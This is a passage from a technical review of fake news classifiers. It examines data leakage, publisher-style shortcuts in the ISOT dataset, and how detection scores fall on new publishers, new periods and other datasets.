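*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the answer, created by the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link doesn't hold in the cases the researchers want to draw conclusions about, so the test score is usually too high. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took medication for it. Copies of the same item in the training and test sets are another form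 of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers.

A shortcut is a rule that works on a benchmark but fails under other conditions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer depended on shape, because it had learned to classify by location. Test pictures with the original arrangement could not have revealed this, since classifying by location or by shape gives the same answers on them.

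Researchers can delete a leaked field or a duplicate article once they find it, but a shortcut based on writing style is much harder to remove because style affects the whole text.

### Why ISOT can't teach a model to tell style from truth

Two rules fit the ISOT data equally well. One flags every article that isn't in Reuters style, and the other flags every article that is false. A model could learn which rule is right only from articles on which they give different answers, such as a false article in Reuters style that is labelled fake. Verma points out that ISOT has no such articles, because it doesn't include both true and false articles from the same publisher. Training will therefore favour the style rule, because recognising a news agency's style is far easier than checking facts.

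The publisher-wide labels may even favour the style rule, since an accurate report on a flagged site still counts as fake.

Verma describes the problem with mutual information, $I(s;y)$, which measures how much a publisher's style $s$ reveals about the label $y$. In the cleaned corpus, 46.1% of the articles are fake, so $I(s;y)$ can be at most about 0.996 bits. It reaches that maximum if style always identifies the publisher. It would be much lower in a stream of news where the same publishers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

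This argument shows only that a high ISOT score can't distinguish a model that assesses truth from one that recognises publishers. Verma's experiments test which explanation fits better.

### A simple model as a measuring instrument

Verma mainly used linear classifiers on weighted word counts. The weight of a word or two-word phrase $t$ in an article is

$$(1 + \ln \text{tf}_t)\left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+n_t} + 1\right),$$

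where $\text{tf}_t$ is how often the term occurs in the article, $N$ is the number of training articles and $n_t$ is how many of them contain the term. The software then scales each article's weights so that long articles don't dominate. Before this scaling, with 27,177 training articles, a word that occurs in 100 of them gets about five times the weight of an equally frequent word in the article that occurs in 20,000 of them.

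A linear classifier gives each term one coefficient, so a researcher can see which words push an article towards "fake" and delete them. This is much harder with a transformer. Verma also fine-tuned one, DistilBERT, on the same articles to see whether a more capable model would behave differently.

| Model | F1 on a random test set |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.9558 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9814 |
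| Linear support vector machine | 0.9901 |
| Passive-aggressive classifier | 0.9905 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9993 |

The passive-aggressive classifier, a linear model that adjusts its coefficients only when it misclassifies an article or the article falls too close to the decision boundary, made 68 errors on 7,766 test articles. DistilBERT made about five. Verma also ran the linear procedure with shuffled labels to check that the software wasn't leaking the correct ones. The ROC-AUC was 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

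### Three leaks

The subject field of each ISOT article has one of two values if the article is real ("politicsNews" or "worldnews") and one of six others if it is fake ("News", "politics", "left-news", "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east"). A classifier given this field and none of the article's text had an F1 of 1.000. The blog post *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* reports the same score from a separate run on the subject and date fields.

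The leak is easy to overlook because the subject names are so similar. *FakeSwarm* (2023) describes the subjects of the two classes as overlapping and therefore useless for telling the classes apart. It does report that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and it removes the source information.

That source tag is the second leak. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. These figures imply that a rule labeling every article without the name as fake would make about 180 errors on the whole corpus, for an accuracy of 99.6%. To fix this, Verma removed both the opening dateline, such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -", and every other mention of the agency.

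The third leak consists of 6,251 duplicate texts, 6,026 of them fake. In a random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles, or 19.4%, also appeared word for word in the training set. This is a minimum, since the check doesn't detect lightly edited copies.

| Input to logistic regression | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, no cleaning | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
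| Source tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates and source tag removed | 0.9814 |

The 1.21-point fall from 0.9935 to 0.9814 comes from closing two leaks, the source tag and the duplicates. Verma attributes it to closing all three, but the model that scored 0.9935 already had no access to the subject field. Removing the duplicates also lowers the share of fake articles, so their effect on the score isn't due only to memorisation.

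The fall is small because a model can classify most of these articles correctly without the leaks. The leaks can still be harmful, because a study that kept the subject field could report a perfect score for a model that had learned nothing from the text.

### What remains after cleaning

Verma next looked for the source of the remaining F1 of 0.9814. Logistic regression needed few training articles. Its F1 was 0.680 with 135 articles, 0.870 with 271, and 0.933 with 543, or 2% of the training set. Adding the other 26,634 articles raised F1 by less than 0.05.

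Fast learning shows that the classes are easy to separate, but not that the distinguishing feature is irrelevant to truth. A model would also learn quickly if all the fake articles made the same false claim, such as that vaccines contain microchips. The words that the model relied on are stronger evidence that the feature is irrelevant. The twenty with the largest coefficients include "said", "washington", "minister" and the names of four weekdays, as well as "video", "image", "featured", "getty" and "watch". The first group is typical of news agency reports, which attribute statements and give the day of an event, and the second is typical of websites with embedded videos and credited photographs. Naming the day or using a photograph from Getty Images does not make a report true or false.

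Deleting the strongest words did surprisingly little damage:

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

After Verma removed each word along with every two-word phrase containing it, the model could still separate the classes using thousands of weaker clues. Headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.927. Nine versions of the word-count method, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, all scored between 0.977 and 0.984. Filtering out a list of suspicious words therefore can't make ISOT a test of truthfulness.

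### New subjects

Verma split the articles by subject instead of at random. The training and validation sets contained real articles from "politicsNews" and fake ones from "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set contained real articles from "worldnews" and fake ones from the other three subjects. Only about 1,300 of those fake articles remained after cleaning, so fakes made up 11.9% of the test set, compared with 46.1% in the random split.

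| | Linear, random split | Linear, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
| Test F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| Precision | 0.9933 | 0.7011 | 0.9997 | 0.1489 |
| Recall | 0.9877 | 0.9498 | 0.9989 | 0.9992 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

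The linear model in the table is the passive-aggressive classifier. On the new subjects, DistilBERT still detected nearly every fake article, but it also labeled about 77% of the real ones as fake. That is roughly 7,500 Reuters articles, compared with about one article in the random split.

The validation score did not predict the poor test performance because the validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles. Someone choosing a model by validation F1 would have picked DistilBERT, which did far worse on the test. The pattern was the same across five random seeds, with validation F1 averaging 0.9999 and test F1 averaging 0.2575.

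Publisher style alone doesn't explain this failure. The real articles in the test set also came from Reuters, so a model that had learned to recognise Reuters style should have classified most of them as real. DistilBERT may have learned something narrower, such as the combination of Reuters style and US politics, and treated everything else as fake. Verma acknowledges that the subject field reflects topic, publication section and collection time together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that the model relied on features that changed with the subject.

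### How much of the fall comes from prevalence and the threshold?

Prevalence, the share of fake items, affects F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the relation. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $a$, it can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + a\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}.$$

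When fakes are rare, the factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is large, so each percentage point in the false positive rate produces more false positives per fake. The factor is 1.2 at a prevalence of 46.1% and 7.4 at 11.9%.

Verma measured F1 on the new subjects at the old prevalence by testing on fewer real articles. The formula gives the missing comparison, the F1 each model would have had at the new prevalence with its old error rates.

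| | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, error rates from the random split | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT, error rates on new subjects | 0.689 | 0.259 |
| Linear model, error rates from the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Linear model, error rates on new subjects | 0.943 | 0.807 |

For DistilBERT, lower prevalence alone would have barely lowered the score, because the model made almost no false positives in the random split. The new error rates alone would have lowered it by 31 points, and the two changes together lowered it by 74. Attributing a fixed share of the loss to prevalence would therefore be misleading, because the extra false positives lowered the score much more when fakes were rare.

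The same applies to the linear model. Verma attributes most of its 18-point fall to prevalence and a badly placed threshold. Restoring the old prevalence brings F1 back to 0.943, but the lower prevalence would have reduced F1 by less than two points if the false positive rate had stayed at 0.6% instead of rising to 5.5%.

A better threshold would have prevented much of the loss. With the best threshold for the new test set, DistilBERT's F1 would have been 0.802 instead of 0.259, and the linear model's 0.889 instead of 0.807. The scores still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, but the original threshold was far too low for the new subjects. Verma found the better thresholds using the test labels, so a real user would first need to label a sample of articles on each new subject.

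Average precision depends on prevalence, though Verma treats its fall as free from that effect. It doesn't depend on a single threshold, but it is an average of precision values, and Williams shows that precision changes with prevalence at any given recall. Converting the average precision values to the old prevalence with Williams's formula gives upper limits of 0.977 for DistilBERT and 0.991 for the linear model. The loss in ranking quality at equal prevalence is therefore between 2.3 and 12.9 points for DistilBERT and between 0.8 and 5.2 points for the linear model.

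ROC-AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, also fell further for DistilBERT (3.5 points) than for the linear model (1.2 points). The test set was the same for both models, so the linear model's lead there is real, even though average precision exaggerates how much each model's performance fell.

### Did the larger model rely more on shortcuts?

Verma concludes that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut more efficiently. The results are consistent with this. DistilBERT's best average precision across five random seeds was 0.923, below the linear model's 0.948.

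But Verma removed punctuation and digits from the linear model's text and kept them in DistilBERT's. This difference might explain DistilBERT's worse result on new subjects, because punctuation and number formats offer additional shortcuts that can raise the score on familiar articles and mislead the model on others. Verma argues that it can't be the explanation, because the difference gave DistilBERT an advantage. Training DistilBERT on the stripped text would show how much the difference mattered.

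DistilBERT is a small model, with six layers and about 66 million weights. Verma trained it for two passes with standard settings, without tuning them. Doubling the text limit from 256 to 512 tokens changed the F1 in the random split by only 0.0001, so text length seems to have mattered little, at least on familiar subjects. The result for this one model shows that a model can have near-perfect validation scores and still fail severely, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa or DeBERTa would fail as badly.

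The audit includes no ensemble either. Averaging several models trained on the same subjects would probably not help much if they all learned to label world news as fake. Combining DistilBERT with the linear model might work better than DistilBERT alone, because the linear model correctly labeled about 95% of the real articles on the new subjects. The result would depend on how confident DistilBERT was about the real articles it labeled as fake.

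### Why a split by date did little harm

Verma also trained the models on earlier articles and tested them on later ones. The linear model's F1 was 0.977, or 0.991 after matching the class balance of the random split. DistilBERT's was 0.992. These scores seem at first to conflict with Thibault and colleagues' finding that dates alone predicted ISOT's labels with an F1 of 0.877.

Dates help predict the labels because the mix of real and fake articles changes over time. Some months contain only fake articles. In Verma's split, about half of the earlier articles are fake, compared with 11.3% of those in the test period. A classifier given the date can learn which periods contain mostly fakes if its training set includes articles from those periods.

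Verma's models did not receive the date, and the split left out the periods with only one class. The test articles were also later than all the training articles, so a model couldn't use what it had learned about the mix of real and fake articles in a particular month. But style was a stronger clue than the date, and a model could still use it because Reuters kept its conventions throughout 2016 and 2017, and the other sites apparently kept theirs.

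A split by date is still useful for testing whether a classifier can cope with new events. On this corpus, however, a good result would be falsely reassuring, because the split doesn't remove the link between publisher and label.

### From ISOT to LIAR

To test the models outside the corpus, Verma trained them on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and applied them to 1,267 statements from LIAR, counting statements with the three lower truth grades as fake.

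| Model | ROC-AUC on LIAR |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.540 |
| Passive-aggressive classifier | 0.562 |
| DistilBERT | 0.569 |

DistilBERT's ROC-AUC was only 0.57, meaning that it gave a random fake statement a higher "fake" score than a random real one 57% of the time. The standard error with this many statements is about 0.016, so the models probably learned something that applies to LIAR, but far too little to be useful. None was as accurate as calling every statement real, which would be right 56.4% of the time. A lack of shared vocabulary doesn't explain the failure, since every LIAR statement contained at least one term that the linear models knew.

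The fall looks larger than it should because LIAR is hard even for models trained on it. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025), a support vector machine trained on LIAR's word counts sorted 62.4% of the statements correctly into two classes. In *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection*, RoBERTa scored 62% on LIAR and 98% on a dataset of articles. The ISOT models' scores on LIAR should therefore be compared with about 62%, not with their 99% on ISOT.

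LIAR's statements are also short, so they offer few cues to a model that relies on style. Verma acknowledges that the experiment changes both the source and the type of text, and that a test on full articles would be cleaner. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) ran such a test in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*. The macro F1 of a BERT model trained on ISOT fell from 0.999 to 0.354 and 0.224 on two other article collections. Text length is therefore not the only reason ISOT models fail on other datasets.

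### Six cheap checks

Verma proposes six practices for studies that use ISOT or similar datasets. The linear-model experiments took about twelve minutes in total on one ordinary processor, and the experiments with a single DistilBERT seed took another 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

| Check | What researchers should do | Result on ISOT |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | train on fields such as the subject, without the text | F1 of 1.000 |
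| Small sample | train on 1% to 2% of the articles | F1 of 0.933 from 543 articles |
| Duplicates | count test articles that also occur in the training set | 19.4% |
| New subjects or publishers | keep some out of training and test on them | F1 of 0.807 (linear), 0.259 (DistilBERT) |
| Prevalence | report average precision, and F1 at equal prevalence | F1 of 0.943 (linear), 0.689 (DistilBERT) |
| Validation | don't treat the validation score as evidence about new data | 0.9995 before a test F1 of 0.259 |

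A perfect score from metadata, or a large share of duplicates, is a clear fault in the evaluation. A high score from a small sample is only a reason to investigate, since some legitimate tasks are easy. Average precision is comparable only at equal prevalence, for the reason Williams gives.

ROC-AUC does not depend on the proportion of fake articles in the test set, but it can be high even when the threshold is poor. The linear model's ROC-AUC was 0.987 on new subjects, even though 30% of the articles it flagged as fake were real. Researchers should also report precision and recall at the threshold they intend to use.

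These checks can expose a shortcut, but they can't supply the examples a model would need to learn a better rule. For that, Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, such as reports that an outlet later corrected or retracted. Someone would have to judge each article separately, an expense that ISOT avoids by labeling articles by publisher.

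## Do the scores hold for unfamiliar publishers, periods and datasets?

Scores usually fall when researchers test a model on publishers or datasets that it did not train on. The effect of time alone is smaller and less consistent. Researchers measure these effects by changing how they divide the articles into training and test sets.

| Test | How researchers divide the articles | What else may change |
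|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint split | no publisher is in both the training and the test part | topics, political leaning |
| Chronological split | train on earlier articles, test on later ones | the mix of publishers, the share of fakes |
| Cross-dataset test | train on one dataset, test on another | publishers, topics, period, text length, the meaning of "fake" |

A source-disjoint split can keep the period, labelling method and type of text the same, so a lower score is easier to trace to the publishers. A cross-dataset test is closer to real use, but it changes almost everything at once, so a low score has many possible causes.

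### New publishers

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, compared random and source-disjoint splits on NELA-GT-2018, where every article has its publisher's label. For the source-disjoint split, they randomly assigned each website, with all its articles, to the training, validation or test set, and repeated this five times. Both classes had the same number of articles, so guessing would be right half the time.

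| Model | Input | Random split | Source-disjoint split (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | title | 77.45% | 67.18% (4.13) |
| RoBERTa | title | 85.22% | 70.40% (4.28) |
| RoBERTa | title and article | 96.94% | 80.36% (11.91) |

RoBERTa's error rate on full articles rose from 3% to almost 20%. The model was still 13 points ahead of the linear baseline, which was given only titles. All three models kept 58% to 65% of their advantage over guessing, so on this measure the larger model did not lose more than the simple one.

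The size of the fall is uncertain. RoBERTa's accuracy was above 90% in the best of the five runs and below 60% in the worst. A rough 95% confidence interval for the mean is 66% to 95%. Someone who tried only one source-disjoint split could have concluded either that the problem was minor or that the classifier was nearly useless.

To test whether memorising publishers could produce the high score, Zhou and colleagues returned to the random split and shuffled the labels among the websites. All articles from one site still shared a label, but the label no longer reflected reliability. A model could succeed only by recognising the site and remembering its arbitrary label. RoBERTa scored 95.04% with titles and articles, only two points less than with the true labels.

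A model trained on shuffled labels could do no better than guess on new websites, so a random-split score of 97% doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about reliability. The experiment shows what RoBERTa can do from memory, but with the true labels it didn't rely on memory alone. If it had, its accuracy on new sites would have been about 50% instead of 80%.

Some of the accuracy on new sites probably came from their similarity to training sites. Zhou and colleagues divided each new site's distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance to the nearest one with the same label. This ratio was about twice as high for the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best as for the ten it classified worst. The evidence is partly circular because the distances came from RoBERTa's own vectors, which training had already arranged by label.

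### Which publishers are missing?

*Yesterday's News* tests publishers, topics and events separately on a much larger collection, with 4.2 million articles that 488 publishers released between 2017 and 2022. Its authors removed duplicates and masked each publisher's references to itself, which leaves fewer clues to memorise. They trained DeBERTaV3 with almost all its weights frozen and measured the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

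$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count correct "fake" and "real" answers, $FP$ counts real articles flagged as fake and $FN$ counts missed fakes. MCC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. If the classes are equally large and the error rates are the same in both, an MCC of 0.46 means an accuracy of 73%.

| Left out of training | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on the left-out articles |
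|---|---|---|
| Least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The type of publisher mattered more than whether the publisher was new. The model did fairly well on small publishers that were not in its training data, as long as it had trained on others from across the political spectrum. When it trained without right-leaning publishers, its MCC on them was 0.19, or about 60% accuracy under the same assumptions. Conspiracy sites were easy to classify even when the model had trained on none, probably because they cover unusual subjects. The model did need training examples of sites in the "questionable" class, which often imitate ordinary news.

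Even the random split gave an MCC of only 0.46, far below what RoBERTa's 97% would imply. The masking and the greater number of publishers probably made the task harder, and the frozen encoder limited what the model could learn. The same kind of model, trained to name an article's publisher, reached an MCC of only 0.18. A fully fine-tuned model might memorise more, and its score might fall further on new publishers.

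### A publisher's record as evidence

It is reasonable to consider the publisher when judging an article. If past checks found that 30% of one site's stories were false and 1% of another's, an unchecked story from the first site is about 30 times as likely to be false, provided the sites haven't changed. Readers and moderators reason this way, and few stylistic cues are as informative.

A list of publishers can hold this information more reliably than a neural network's weights. An editor can see why the list flags an article and correct an entry when a site changes, whereas a classifier that has memorised the site's style has no entry to correct. *Yesterday's News* mentions two sites, Viral News Network and Infinite Unknown, that changed owners while the articles were being collected. The username and domain lookup from the COVID-19 contest was a simple version of such a list.

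Zhou and colleagues point out that once a list blocks the known unreliable sites, the remaining job is to classify sites with few or no labelled articles. A source-disjoint test measures how well a model does that job. They also took a majority vote over each new site's articles to label the whole site:

| Method | Accuracy on new sites (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 69.29% (0.56) |
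| Logistic regression, titles | 79.28% (5.27) |
| RoBERTa, titles | 87.83% (10.44) |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 85.14% (8.00) |

RoBERTa beat the majority baseline by 16 to 19 points, a real success on sites that no list would cover. It would still mislabel about one new site in seven or eight. Accuracy was lower for sites with fewer than 100 articles, and a newly launched site has few articles. It also made many errors on sites with more than 1,000 articles. Voting corrects scattered errors, but it can't help when the model misclassifies a site's usual style.

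A label that is correct for a site can also be wrong for an individual article. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The dataset labels it unreliable because of the newspaper's rating, although the BBC ran much the same story.

*Yesterday's News* reports a manual review of 157 articles from reliable and unreliable publishers, which found 30 of them not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers in the "questionable" or conspiracy classes. The publisher's class was therefore strong evidence of an article's credibility, but most of the articles were acceptable even though the sample deliberately included many unreliable publishers. A classifier that predicted publisher labels perfectly would still flag many sound articles.

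### Later articles and new events

The age of the training data seems to matter little when articles are labelled according to their publisher and the publishers stay the same. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018 and tested it on each month of 2019, and accuracy showed no clear trend as the gap grew. They warned that a longer gap or a major event such as COVID-19 might change this.

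*Yesterday's News* covers both cases. Leaving every COVID-19 article out of training did no harm, as the table above shows. The new vocabulary apparently mattered less than the familiar way in which each publisher wrote about the pandemic. The results were more mixed across years:

| Test year | Trained on 2018 | Trained on 2020 | Trained on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
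| 2019 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2020 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

A model trained on 2020 articles had almost as high an MCC score on articles from 2022, but a much lower one on articles from 2017. The time gap alone does not explain this, because a model trained on 2018 articles did worse on articles from 2017, only one year away, than on those from 2022. Scores were higher when the training and test collections shared more publishers.

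Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on NELA-GT-2019, and its macro F1 fell from 0.787 on that year's articles to 0.613 on NELA-GT-2020. The labelling policy was the same, but the later collection covers about twice as many outlets, and the share of fakes among the articles the researchers used rose from 22% to 52%. A classifier can therefore do much worse on the next year's collection, but this test can't show how much of the fall is due to the passage of time.

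Splitting the data by time should matter more when the labels describe individual claims. Suppose a rumour dataset contains 200 posts that repeat one false story about a shooting. A random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the model can label the test posts by recognising the story. With a chronological split, the model has to judge new stories. The effect is weaker with publisher labels, because reliable and unreliable sites often cover the same events. For example, more than 60 outlets in NELA-GT-2018 published over 100 articles about the US–Canada–Mexico trade deal within two days.

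### Unfamiliar datasets

In *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, Iceland (2023) trained six transformers and six older methods on each of five datasets, using only titles or short statements. The study's version of LIAR leaves out the two middle truthfulness grades.

| Dataset | Larger class | Best transformer | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 52% | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| LIAR, clear cases | 56% | 69.7% | 64.4% |
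| Kaggle "Fake News" | 51% | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| FakeNewsNet | 75% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| COVID-19 news | 66% | 80.3% | 73.7% |

A transformer had the highest accuracy on every dataset, but RoBERTa scored 99.9% on ISOT and only 67.4% on LIAR. The choice of dataset affected accuracy far more than the choice between RoBERTa and an older method.

Iceland then tested every trained model on the other four datasets. ELECTRA and XLNet did best among the transformers, but most of their F1 scores were close to 50 out of 100. The main exceptions came from models trained on the Kaggle dataset. Two kinds of boosted decision trees, AdaBoost and XGBoost, did better, with nearly all their scores above 50. AdaBoost models trained on ISOT, LIAR or Kaggle scored at least 74.8 on FakeNewsNet and the COVID-19 news.

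This result is weaker than it looks, because F1 in this study treats "true" as the class to find. If a share $\pi$ of the items is true, a model that calls everything true has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

That gives 86 on FakeNewsNet and 80 on the COVID-19 news. A score of 75 on these datasets therefore doesn't require any skill.

AdaBoost's design makes this explanation likely. Each model combined 50 one-word rules, using words such as "video" and "hillary". Only 12% to 26% of the titles in the two datasets contained any of a model's words, and the model gave all the other titles the same label. Iceland notes that the models must have labelled many titles true, but still takes the high scores as a sign that the words indicate fake news. The transformers' poor transfer remains a problem, but the study doesn't show that boosted trees are a better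 choice.

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison with ten datasets in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*. DeBERTa's median F1 was 0.865 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.535 when it was tested on a different one. Logistic regression, the older method, again fell less, from 0.765 to 0.520, but still scored slightly lower than DeBERTa on different datasets.

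Training on a larger dataset did not always improve results on other article collections. DeBERTa had an average F1 of 0.68 on other collections after training on 500 celebrity articles, half of them fake, but 0.49 after training on ISOT's 44,000 articles. The celebrity collection's real articles, unlike ISOT's, don't all come from one news agency.

Differences in labels account for some of the failures. Two of the ten datasets label satire as real, so a model that has learned to treat invented stories as fake will score lower on them. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated one of their analyses without the satire datasets, so satire isn't the main explanation.

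In *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, Sikosana (2026) used two COVID-19 collections and removed exact duplicates across the splits. Sikosana trained and tested each model within one collection, so the study doesn't measure transfer between them, although its subtitle calls it a "cross-corpus benchmark". The study also leaves out pretrained transformers.

| Model | Macro F1 on COVID19-FNIR | Macro F1 on CONSTRAINT |
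|---|---|---|
| Best single neural network | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 0.996 | 0.927 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.957 |

Sikosana concludes that the ranking of neural networks depends on the dataset. But on COVID19-FNIR the five networks differ by at most 0.0012, less than the variation between runs, so they can hardly be ranked. The linear model's three-point lead over the ensemble on CONSTRAINT is much clearer. COVID19-FNIR takes its false items from fact-checking sites and its true ones from news publishers. This difference in sources remains after duplicates are removed, and it may be why every type of model scored above 0.98.

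### Does pooling datasets help?

Combining several datasets makes the training data less narrow, but models may still have trouble with unfamiliar datasets. Kumar and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets in *FakeDiverse a curated multi-source news corpus for context-aware fake news detection*, and they report that their models had trouble with datasets outside the pool. BERT reached 98% accuracy and DeBERTa 99%, but these scores come from an 80:20 split of the pool, so they measure performance on more articles from the same ten datasets.

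*FinFakeBERT* (Fazlija, Bakiji and Dauti, 2025) pooled eight datasets, with 239,389 articles after cleaning. BERT scored 98.6% on a held-out tenth of the articles. The paper then applied the model to real financial news, where every "fake" answer counts as a false alarm.

| Source of real news | False alarms, title only | False alarms, title and text |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 28.4% | 3.6% |
| Motley Fool | 51.7% | 4.8% |
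| Reuters | 34.7% | not tested |

The title-only results are very poor, partly because the inputs are so short. Fazlija and colleagues had removed all texts under 30 words from the training pool, so it contained nothing as short as a headline. The results with title and text are much better and are a fairer test of the change to financial news, but they don't show how many financial fakes the model would catch.

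The data may also be seriously mislabelled. The paper's overview lists all 52,462 items in a "Guardian data set" as fake, and the other sources contain too few fakes to account for the number left after cleaning. If these items are ordinary articles from the Guardian newspaper, over a third of the fake class before cleaning was mainstream journalism. A random split could not reveal this mistake, because the test set would contain the same wrong labels.

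Dell’Oglio and colleagues measured the effect of pooling more directly. In one experiment, they trained DeBERTa on 2,000 items, 100 real and 100 fake from each of the ten datasets, and tested it on the remaining items. Its median F1 was 0.85, almost as high as with separate models trained on each full dataset. In another, they trained it on all the items in nine datasets and tested it on the tenth. The median F1 was only 0.60, although the training sets had between about 27,000 and 71,000 items.

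Training on 200 labelled items from the dataset it was tested on helped DeBERTa more than training on tens of thousands from other datasets. On the CONSTRAINT posts, for example, its F1 was 0.97 when it trained on that dataset, 0.89 when 200 of the posts were in a mixed training set, and 0.60 when it trained only on the other nine datasets.

### What has narrowed the gap

Training on a greater variety of publishers helps a model classify articles from new ones. *Yesterday's News* repeated its test on new publishers after reducing the training data to the most prolific publisher in each class. The average gap in MCC between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5, even though each training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. Adding the second and third most prolific publishers narrowed the gap again. ISOT, which takes all its real news from one publisher, resembles the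 worst case in this experiment.

Kishi and colleagues added NELA-GT-2019 to smaller datasets and gave each article its publisher's label. This raised cross-dataset F1 by 27.0 points on average, while F1 within the original datasets fell by only 0.7 points. The first two columns of the table show averages over the two small datasets other than the one tested.

| Test set | Trained on another small dataset | Same, plus NELA | NELA alone |
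|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Kaggle | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

NELA alone did about as well as NELA with a small dataset added, so the gain came almost entirely from NELA. Some of the improvement on ISOT may come from familiar publishers, since the NELA series includes Reuters. The score reached only 0.60 on FakeNewsNet, which is mostly celebrity news, while NELA is mostly political news.

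The Kaggle results may be unreliable. No model in the study scored above 0.71 on that test set, not even one trained on the same dataset. By contrast, most of Iceland's transformers were about 96% accurate on a random split of what appears to be the same competition's training data. Faulty labels in the official test set could explain the difference. Without the Kaggle tests, the average gain would barely change, at 26.7 points.

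Kishi and colleagues also used the NELA articles without their labels, training BERT to give stable answers when its input changed slightly (virtual adversarial training). This raised F1 within the original datasets by 0.7 points, but on other datasets it often had little effect on performance or even reduced it. Making a model's answers more stable doesn't correct a wrong distinction it has learned.

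Changing the model's design has brought a smaller gain. MERMAID, which Dell'Oglio and colleagues included in their comparison, combines several specialised networks and learns which of them to use for each text. It is the closest model to an ensemble of transformers in these transfer tests. When one dataset was left out of training, MERMAID's median F1 was 0.645, compared with DeBERTa's 0.60. It did better than DeBERTa on eight of the ten datasets, and its average over all ten was about four points higher. With only 2,000 mixed training items, however, MERMAID scored 0.67, far below DeBERTa's 0.85. The scores of large language models that answer from a prompt fell little or not at all between datasets, but these models had not been trained on any of the datasets.

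A small sample from the new field can also help, if it is varied. Fazlija and colleagues trained their pooled model further on 233 fake financial articles, which they found through fraud cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and 233 real ones. When all the real training articles came from Bloomberg, the false alarm rate on Bloomberg's titles and texts fell from 3.6% to 2.2%, but the rate on Motley Fool's rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. When they came from Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, the rate fell to 2.9% on Bloomberg and 2.5% on Motley Fool.

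## What happens when news is rewritten or written by AI?

Rewriting an article can change its style without changing its claims. A classifier that relies on style may label the new version differently, even though the correct label is the same. Language models have made such rewriting easy, and honest news organisations use them too.

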